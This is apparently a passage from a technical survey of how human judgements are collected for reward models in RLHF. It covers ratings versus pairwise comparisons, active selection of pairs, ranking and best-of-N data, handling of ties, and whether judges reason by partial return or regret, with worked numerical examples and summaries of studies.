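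In another version, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers instead of just displaying them. The differences went in the same direction but shrank to about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. All these policies come from one small and now very old model family, and every reward model was trained on AI labels, so the experiments don't show how much reward models trained on human ratings would differ from those trained on human comparisons.

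### Preferring the answer with the lower score

Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their judgements for 50 instructions. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question based on the word "peeling". The question had to be 15 to 30 words long, mention PersonX and PersonY once each, and have PersonX as its answer.

Neither of Alpaca's two answers contained a blank. One was a question about whether PersonX or PersonY was better at peeling oranges, with a note that PersonX should count as the expert. The other was a short story in which PersonX peels an orange, refuses PersonY a sip of the juice, and then relents. It ends with the question of who is peeling the orange.

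Three workers rated the plain question 4, 4 and 5, and three rated the story 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three workers who compared the two answers chose the story.

Their explanations suggest why. Workers who saw the story alone could compare it only with the instruction, so they went through the rules and found that it broke nearly all of them. Workers who saw both answers chose between them on other qualities, since both answers lacked the blank. One of them found the plain question "kind of boring in comparison". Psychologists call these two situations *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*, and they call it a *preference reversal* when two ways of asking produce opposite rankings.

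An example with invented numbers shows how this would affect a reward model. Suppose the plain question scores 0.6 for following the rules and 0.2 for interest, while the story scores 0.2 and 0.8. Judges who see one answer at a time weight rule-following at 0.8 and interest at 0.2, while judges who see both answers weight them at 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Plain question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
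| Seen together | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

A reward model trained on ratings would learn the first row, and one trained on comparisons would learn the second. Each would accurately predict its own judges' responses, but the two models would give different answers the highest reward.

It is less clear how often this happens. Different people did the rating and the comparing in the example, so we don't know that anyone reversed their own preference. It is also unclear which method favours denser answers. According to the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, raters favour denser answers and comparers favour accuracy, but in this pair the raters scored the dense story poorly and the comparers preferred it.

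In one test, they kept the same 1 to 7 scale but had workers score both answers side by side instead of separately. The side-by-side scores disagreed with the separate ratings about which answer was better on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct comparisons did. This suggests that seeing the other answer matters more than whether the judge gives a number or a choice. Noise could again explain much of the disagreement, since the study didn't repeat the separate ratings to measure their consistency.

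Survey researchers have compared ratings with rankings for much longer, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* summarizes two of their studies. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found that rankings and ratings captured overall preferences about equally well but picked up different aspects of them. McCarty and Shrum (2000) found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more finely and produced fewer extreme scores.

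Comparing outputs side by side can also draw attention to an irrelevant difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges by adding a distracting feature to one of the answers. The models switched their preference far more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. Coarse scores may explain part of this gap, because a bias too slight to move an answer from 4 to 5 can still decide a close comparison. Human judges may not be as easily distracted as the models were.

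### When comparing beats scoring

People's ratings can contain less information than their comparisons, even though scores can be turned into an order and an order can't be turned back into scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers, randomly assigning each worker to a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

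| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted scores | Time, comparison | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
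| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison did better every time. People evidently don't compare two circles by estimating both areas and subtracting. The times are medians for the whole task, and the comparison version may have been faster partly because it grouped the questions into pairs and so needed fewer answers.

The advantage was only 2 points for the taglines and 5 for the search results, the two tasks most like judging a model's answers. Those tasks also have no correct answers, so "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another.

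Fewer errors per judgement don't settle the matter, because a comparison yields only one bit and a score can yield more. Shah and colleagues modelled the trade-off by giving each item $j$ a true quality $w_j$. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison reports which of two items is ahead after noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ has blurred the difference. With $d$ items and $n$ judgements spread evenly, the best achievable squared error per item in the worst case is

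$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } C\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on how widely the qualities are spread relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so the choice comes down to the two noise levels and $C$. Unfortunately the theorem only places $C$ within a very wide range. Its upper limit is never below 80, so it guarantees a win for comparisons only when scoring noise is about nine times comparison noise.

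Under the same model, a comparison of two close answers carries $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information that a numerical estimate of their difference would carry with the same noise. If judges compared by scoring both answers in their heads and subtracting, a comparison would carry 64% of the information in the two scores. Comparing directly has to cut the noise by more than a fifth to make up the loss, which looks achievable for circles and doubtful for taglines. The percentage also falls as the gap widens, so comparisons are better for ordering answers of similar quality than for measuring how far apart two answers are. With a gap of twice the noise, judges pick the better answer 98% of the time and the comparison carries only 13% of the information.

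Shah and colleagues advise trying both ratings and comparisons on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. A condolence letter has no known answer, so a developer can measure only how well judges agree, and judges can agree on a mistake.

### The same experts in both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people give both ratings and comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five, and each panel judged a different 50 of the 150 paintings on overall quality and four narrower criteria, such as composition. The specialists first rated each painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate each level. After a two-day break, they compared pairs.

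The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This gap overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each expert's ranking drew on about 24 comparisons per painting but only one rating. In a fairer test, which used single judgements on the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing and on 29% when their ratings decided the order. Even this may overstate the advantage, since the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them.

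One reason for the difference is that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. The advantage of comparing was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparisons help most when the question is vague.

Comparing was more consistent but took about 108 hours, while rating took 7. The extra time depends on how many outputs are being ordered. Two answers to a prompt need one comparison or two ratings, five answers need ten comparisons or five ratings, and 50 paintings have 1,225 possible pairs, of which each panel judged half. For the usual RLHF task of judging two answers, comparing could easily be faster.

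Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons of paintings. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the levels of the scale, and comparisons to set the order. Two statistical methods then gave nearly identical scores, but the scores diverged when the researchers removed the rated anchors. This is good evidence about human judges but not about reward models, because the model they trained to score paintings learned from its own comparisons rather than the experts'.

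### Collecting both for a reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* trained reward models on both ratings and comparisons, collected from human judges of real model answers. For each prompt, three to five judges rated two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

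Here the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found. But the same person gave both judgements in one sitting with both answers in view, and someone who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. Ratings and comparisons can therefore agree almost completely or barely at all, depending on who gives them and what else that person can see at the time.

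The comparisons still added information, because judges consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had equal helpfulness scores. Some of those preferences may come from the guidelines, which told judges to favour the shorter answer if everything else was equal.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7. The gain depended on using real comparisons. When the team replaced them with comparisons converted from the ratings, the score was 92.9. The order of training also mattered, since comparisons followed by ratings reached only 92.2.

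These gaps are small. Sampling error on RewardBench is roughly half a point, and the team reported the saved version of each reward model that scored best on RewardBench, which favours versions that did well by chance. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model recognises that both answers are bad, which is where ratings help. The rating-trained model's scores run from about 0 to 4 and have the same meaning as the judges' ratings. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

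### How much better?

A strength-of-preference scale asks judges for some of the information in a rating without giving up the comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* numbered its three strengths $m = 1$ (slightly better), $2$ (better) and $3$ (much better), and tried three losses. With $\Delta$ for the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, they are

$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

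The margin loss requires a wider gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives a "much better" judgment three times the weight. Suppose a judge found one answer much better and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin loss heavily penalizes a correct ranking with a modest gap. On RewardBench, the reward models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

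The scaled loss can change which answer wins by letting a minority with strong views outvote the majority. If 60 judges find answer A slightly better and 40 find answer B much better, the best fit under the plain loss puts A ahead by $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. The scaled loss gives A a weight of 60 and B a weight of $40 \times 3 = 120$, so B comes out ahead by $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

Strength of preference may matter less when the aim is to rank whole models. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, judges rated each of two answers from 1 to 5, then compared them on a five-point scale. Including strength of preference in the win rate did not change the ranking of the models, though the wider scale helped judges feel confident in their choices. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can hide differences that matter in training, which uses individual pairs.

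Choosing the weights is also a value judgment. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, judges should use "slightly better" only for pairs that don't differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. The scaled loss therefore gives one judge's verdict on an error as much weight as three judges' verdicts on style. The researchers, not the judges, set that ratio when they numbered the scale.

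## Which outputs should judges see, and how many at a time?

A policy can write a thousand different condolence letters for one request, which make 499,500 possible pairs, and a judge may see only one of those pairs. If judges only see pairs of polite letters, the reward model can give almost any score to a letter that jokes about the death, because no judge has compared such a letter with a polite one. The choice of pairs therefore affects what the reward model learns. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as a problem of experimental design, asking which comparisons, put to which judges, would reveal most about the reward on a limited budget.

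### Asking where reward models disagree

In the backflip project, Christiano and colleagues let the reward model help to choose the clips:

1. Train three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons so far, so that each one misses some comparisons and sees others more than once.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the judge will see.
3. Have each reward model predict which clip in each pair the judge will prefer.
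4. Show the judge the pairs on which the three predictions vary most.
5. Add the judge's answers to the data and train again.

Suppose the three models estimate the chance that the judge prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%. The variance is high, so the judge sees the pair. If all three estimates are 50%, the variance is zero and the pair stays in the pool, even though the judge's answer is hard to predict. The method skips such pairs because all three models already rate the clips about equally good, and another answer would improve their predictions little.

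To test this method, the team replaced these pairs with random ones. A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. The researchers called their method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be, but left that to later work. They didn't establish why the method sometimes did worse. One plausible reason is that three models give only a rough measure of uncertainty. Another is that models often disagree most about very unusual clips, so the judge spends time on behaviour that the policy will soon abandon.

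### A Bayesian alternative

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a single reward model and estimate how uncertain its weights are. After ordinary training, they measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. Where it barely rises, other weights would fit the judgements almost as well, so the data have not settled the matter. The Laplace approximation turns this into a bell curve around the fitted weights $\theta_{\text{fit}}$:

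$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{\text{fit}},\, H^{-1}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss. Computing it for a whole language model is impractical, so they compute it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers haven't fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

For each prompt, the policy generates several answers. The first answer in the pair is the one that scores highest under a random draw from the bell curve. The second can be another strong answer, or the one whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two rules, from 0 (only uncertainty counts) to 1 (only strength counts). The table gives the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons.

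| Judgements used | Random pairs | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The policy and reward model were based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another model, PairRM, made the judgements in place of human judges. Active selection beat random pairs at every setting, but guessing would score 50%. Random selection also did slightly worse with 3,500 judgements than with 1,400, so these figures vary for reasons unrelated to selection. The biggest gain, 8.6 points, is the best of five settings in a single run. It came from $\alpha = 1$, which suggests that showing judges strong answers may matter more than showing them uncertain ones.

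These are gains in accuracy for the same number of judgements. Cercola and colleagues measured a saving in judgements only on a numerical problem, finding the lowest point of a five-dimensional test function. Their method needed 200 fewer comparisons to match the final error of an older Bayesian method, not of random choice. Nobody has yet shown that this approach saves human judges any work.

### Random pairs are a strong competitor

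*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection while training language models with direct preference optimisation. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that fresh outputs from a capable policy are already informative, so a random sample is good enough. Active selection did help with stability. In one harmlessness test with Gemma-2B, random pairs led to an average drop of nearly 10 points on standard benchmarks, with wide variation between runs, while active selection led to no drop.

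The method favours pairs with the largest reward gaps, which are where the policy is already most confident of the answer. Choosing by disagreement would favour nearly the opposite pairs, so this doesn't test that approach. The largest models had only 7 billion parameters, and reward models and GPT-5 models did all the judging.

Most of this research uses simulated judges because they are cheap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares many ways of choosing pairs, used a large language model as the judge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels in its main experiments but also includes one of the few tests with human labels. On labels from a crowd of people, no active method beat the version of itself that chose pairs at random. All the methods also predicted the crowd's choices poorly, and the paper's own method assumes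 a single judge. When judges differ, reward models may give conflicting predictions for a pair because people disagree about it, and collecting more labels won't remove that conflict. On this evidence, a team with human judges should start with random pairs and adopt active selection only if it does better in a trial.

### Keeping up with the policy

The evidence is stronger on which policy should supply the outputs. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, where a program again supplied the judgements, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. For the robot tasks, they normally collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a falling rate.

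Early judgements go out of date because the policy's outputs change during training. Suppose judges prefer longer condolence letters up to 200 words and shorter ones after that. The starting policy writes letters of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line from length to score. It learns that longer is better, which fits every comparison in its data, and training then pushes the policy towards 400 words. A million more comparisons of short letters wouldn't help, because the line already fits them. Comparisons of 400-word letters would make the line slope downward, which would be wrong for short letters but right for the letters the policy now writes.

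Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument mathematically and propose a correction that needs no new judgements. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

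If the current policy $\pi$ is three times as likely as the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to generate the preferred answer, and twice as likely to generate the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of $3 \times 2 = 6$ in reward model training. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the current policy tends to generate. The method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy.

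On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs. A large reward model, rather than people, labelled about 278,000 pairs and determined the win rates. In one further experiment that used GPT-4.1 nano for both, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Reweighting accounts for only part of the gain. Each round also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run test, standard training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also much closer to equal than the formula implies, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001 to stop a few comparisons from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million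 into 1.014.

Reweighting also can't make up for missing judgements. If the old data contain no letters over 150 words, reweighting can't show what judges think of 400-word ones. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week, solves that problem but costs more.

### Ranking several outputs at once

A judge who ranks $K$ outputs orders $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 36 pairs for the nine answers in InstructGPT's longest rankings. Collecting those comparisons separately would mean showing 72 answers.

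However, those 36 pairs carry much less information than 36 separate judgements. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. Thirty-six independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders. Each answer also appears in eight pairs, so a judge who misreads one answer can get eight comparisons wrong. And all 36 pairs concern a single prompt, whereas a judge could compare two answers to each of four prompts in almost the same reading time.

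The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as one observation. It assumes that the judge picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a model that treats the three pairwise comparisons as independent gives a 13% probability to a circular result, in which each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other. Plackett-Luce gives such a result zero probability because it models rankings, which can't be circular.

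Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested whether this matters in practice. The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna judged images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The model made four judgements per round, each on two to five images. The table gives the final success rate over five runs. Where there are two numbers, the first is for rankings split into pairs and the second is for whole rankings under Plackett-Luce.

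| Images per judgement | Pairs per round | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 12 | 83% / 74% | 44% / 40% | 36% / 22% |
| 4 | 24 | 84% / 86% | 52% / 48% | 45% / 41% |
| 5 | 40 | 89% / 81% | 47% / 54% | 7% / 26% |

None of the differences between the two treatments was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and ten times as many pairs did not reliably produce a better policy. With five runs and standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Katkuri and colleagues note that people may struggle to rank several outputs that differ only slightly, so human judges might do worse with long lists.

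### Picking the best of N

Judges can also pick the best of $N$ outputs instead of ranking them all. The developer then pairs the winner with a randomly chosen loser, or with the worst output if the judge identifies that too. The resulting pairs are called best-of-N preference data. Unlike best-of-n sampling with a reward model, this selection produces training data. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such data, assuming that the judge always picks the truly best output.

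Their clearest result is for a simplified case in which the rejected output comes from a separate random draw, so it is sometimes better than the winner. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more often an output appears as a winner than in the policy's ordinary output, plus a constant for each prompt. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are no better than $y$. When each individual output is rare, their formula reduces to approximately

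$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\,\log F(y) + c(x)$$

The reward therefore depends on an output's percentile among the policy's own outputs. It ranks outputs correctly, but the gaps between rewards don't measure how much better one output is than another. With $N = 4$, a letter at the 90th percentile scores about 2.1 points above one at the 45th, and a letter at the 2nd percentile scores the same 2.1 points above one at the 1st. A letter's percentile also changes if the other drafts improve. In practice, both outputs come from the same set of $N$, so the better one always wins and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The reward model's limits then determine the scores, which approach those of the simplified case as $N$ grows.

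A larger $N$ widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few examples. But it puts nearly all the winners close to the top, so the data contain few comparisons between outputs of middling quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when judgements are scarce and a smaller $N$ when they are plentiful. In an experiment with text from Llama-3.1-8B and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$.

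For human judges, this advice depends on how hard it is to find the best output. A knockout tournament among 16 outputs takes 15 comparisons, because every output except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues say it needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which would be 4, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 they replace. A large $N$ makes sense for images, where a judge may spot the best at a glance. With letters, a developer who runs a tournament should at least keep the results of all 15 comparisons.

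### Pairs that are too close or too far apart

If 55% of judges prefer one letter, it takes about 400 judgements to be reasonably sure that the split isn't even, compared with about 11 if 80% prefer it. Comparing very similar outputs therefore takes a lot of judging time to detect differences that hardly matter, so Bai and colleagues' decision to discard the weakest preferences makes some sense.

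A judge's verdict on an obvious pair of outputs barely changes the reward model if the model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. An obvious pair is worth showing only when the reward model may rank the outputs incorrectly.

In an analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, the learned gap between two outputs grows with the share of the policy's outputs that fall between them in quality. They recommend including plenty of mediocre answers to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. With simulated judges, adding low-scoring answers to the pool improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding high-scoring answers reduced it.

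### What a tie leaves out

A judge may be unable to choose between two outputs because they seem equally good or because they are too confusing to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained on ties but dropped the pairs that contractors marked "can't tell" because the clips were too confusing. They note that ties remain informative as long as they aren't too common.

Dropping the "can't tell" answers may cause problems when an algorithm chooses pairs on which the reward models disagree. If a judge answers "can't tell" on a confusing pair, the models learn nothing from it and still disagree, so the algorithm is likely to choose similar pairs again. Developers could keep a record of these answers, even outside the training data, and use it to exclude such pairs or give the judge more context.

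A tie also doesn't record how good the two outputs are. In the task of balancing a pendulum, the contractors' instructions warned of many ties in which the pendulum had fallen. Two fallen pendulums and two perfectly balanced ones produce the same training example. A "both bad" button would preserve the difference, provided that training uses it. One way would be to treat the button as saying that each output loses to an imaginary, barely acceptable one with a reward of zero:

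$$-\log \sigma\big(-r(x,A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(x,B)\big)$$

Adding 100 to both rewards would now greatly increase the loss, so these answers help set the constant that comparisons don't determine. They don't show which output is less bad, so the judge would still have to compare the two. If the developer instead throws away every pair marked "both bad", the reward model loses its examples of the outputs that most need a low score.

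## Does the wording of the question change what the reward model learns?

A judge who watches two unfinished clips of a robot and is asked "Which is better?" has to decide what "better" means. It could mean how much reward the robot has earned so far, how sensibly it acted, or how well placed it is when the clip stops. The answer doesn't show which meaning the judge used, so whoever trains the reward model has to assume one. This assumption is a *choice model*, a rule for how a judge's hidden reward leads to a stated choice. Many papers call it a preference model.

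### Three readings of "better"

Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of 50 for reaching its goal and 1 for each coin it picks up, and loses 1 for every move. Each coin can be taken only once. The van starts five moves from the goal. On path A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. On path B, it makes three moves towards the goal. Both clips end after the third move.

*Partial return* is the reward collected during the clip. Path A earns −3 + 2 = −1 and path B earns −3. Given this difference of 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges choose A 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues used this choice model for the backflip, and most later work kept it.

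*Regret* is how much less the van can earn in total after its decisions than if it had made the best ones. From the start, the best plan earns 50 − 5 = 45. Path A earns −1 and leaves the van eight moves from the goal, where it can still earn 42, so its total is 41 and its regret is 4. Path B earns −3 and leaves the van two moves away, where it can still earn 48, so its total is 45 and its regret is 0. A judge who chooses by regret picks A only 2% of the time.

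*Change in expected return* is what the clip earned, plus the van's prospects at the end, minus its prospects at the start. That gives −4 for A and 0 for B, which is just regret with the sign reversed. The two differ only when luck is involved. In symbols, with $V^*(s)$ for the most the van can expect to earn from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the most it can expect after committing to action $a$, the three quantities for a clip are

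$$\text{partial return: } \sum_t r_t \qquad \text{regret: } \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] \qquad \text{change: } \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

The effect of luck can be seen when the van is four moves from the goal, next to a tunnel that is equally likely to drop it one move from the goal or 21 moves away. Entering costs one move, so the average return from entering is −1 + (49 + 29)/2 = 38, compared with 46 for driving straight on. Entering is therefore a bad decision, with a regret of 8. One clip shows the van entering the tunnel and coming out beside the goal, and the other shows it driving one move forward.

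| Choice model | Lucky tunnel | Ordinary step | Chance that judges choose the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Regret | 8 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Change in expected return | +2 | 0 | 88% |

Each of these readings is reasonable. For example, a person can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was foolish.

### What people seem to mean

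Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared how well partial return and regret explain people's choices. They taught workers on Mechanical Turk the rules of a delivery game like the one above, with all rewards in dollars, then showed them pairs of short clips. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

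Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would score 0.69. In terms of probability, regret typically assigned about 57% to the choice people made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss, so neither measure predicts individual choices well. The researchers had designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find. This should have put regret at a disadvantage, because a judge can't measure distance from the best route without some idea of what it is.

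The choice model also affects what a reward model can learn from comparisons. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined matters a lot when a policy decides how long to continue. Adding 2 to the reward for every move in the first example raises the total for both three-move paths by 6, so partial return still predicts 88%. But an ordinary move now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, and a van that never arrives can collect reward forever. Under regret, the same change would alter which decisions are best and therefore which choices are predicted, so the judgements could rule it out.

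Knox and colleagues had to collect extra pairs in which one clip ended early, because without them the partial return model produced a policy worse than random driving. With the extra pairs, both the partial return and regret models led to near-optimal driving when trained on roughly 180 judgements or more. With fewer judgements, the regret model did so more often.

### Training on the wrong assumption

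Nearly everyone trains reward models as though people's choices follow partial return. If those choices follow regret instead, it is a little surprising that RLHF works. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) explain why the error often does limited harm in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

The reward model learns the negative of each move's regret, and training then treats this as reward. In the van example, a move towards the goal gets 0, a move away gets −2 (the move itself and the one needed to undo it), and a move away onto a coin gets −1. Path A's scores correctly add up to −4. Every best move scores 0 and every other move scores less, so a policy that maximises the total still takes the van to the goal. Learning may also be faster, because each score already includes the move's later consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement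 learning algorithm learned faster from these scores than from the true reward.

The constant again causes the trouble. If the reward model adds 1.5 to everything, a move towards the goal scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Driving back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so the van never stops. An error in the other direction can make a policy end a task it should have continued. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where every extra moment counts as zero, brings the constant closer to the right value but doesn't make it exact. Knox and colleagues found that the remaining error could bias a policy towards or against finishing. Someone confident that judges follow regret can avoid the problem by having the agent always take the highest-scoring action, with no further training. All the judges in these experiments were programs that followed regret exactly, in small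 grid worlds.

### Changing the judges to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the choice model and tried to get judges to answer in the way it assumes, rather than taking the obvious route of training the reward model with a better choice model. They aimed to change how people turn their idea of a good outcome into a choice, without changing the idea itself.

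The game was again the delivery van, with clips of up to three moves. Everybody first learned the rules and payoffs and drove the van themselves. Each experiment compared a control group with groups that the researchers pushed towards a particular choice model, in one of three ways:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. The question was "Which shows better behavior?"
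- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with 18 practice pairs, most of them with feedback. The question then asked for that quantity by name, for example "which path has the highest score so far?"
- They changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", one group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return), and another read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

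In one follow-up, people trained on the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different payoffs. The other tested new questions in a version of the van game with random tunnels. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target choice model scores higher. The last column shows whether the reward model trained on their answers led to near-optimal driving more often than one trained on the control group's answers.

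| What changed | Target | People (changed / control) | Match, control | Match, changed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
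| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the number had a large effect, but it isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate the number would already have the reward function. The gain in learned reward for partial return is also hard to interpret. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of that group's data and 21% of the control group's. The partial return model needs such pairs to determine the constant, so some of the improvement may come from the pairs rather than the judges.

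Training worked about as well on people's choices, and a developer could actually do it. People trained on partial return matched that choice model much better than the control group did, yet the reward model trained on their answers did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing constant, because they mostly chose clips at random for this experiment and few of the clips ended early. When they added 50 simulated judgements of pairs in which one path reached the goal early, the partial return group's reward model did better. So getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes doesn't help much if the algorithm can't recover the reward from those answers.

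The people trained on partial return weren't fully convinced by it, either. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those trained on regret averaged 6.3 when asked about their own rule.

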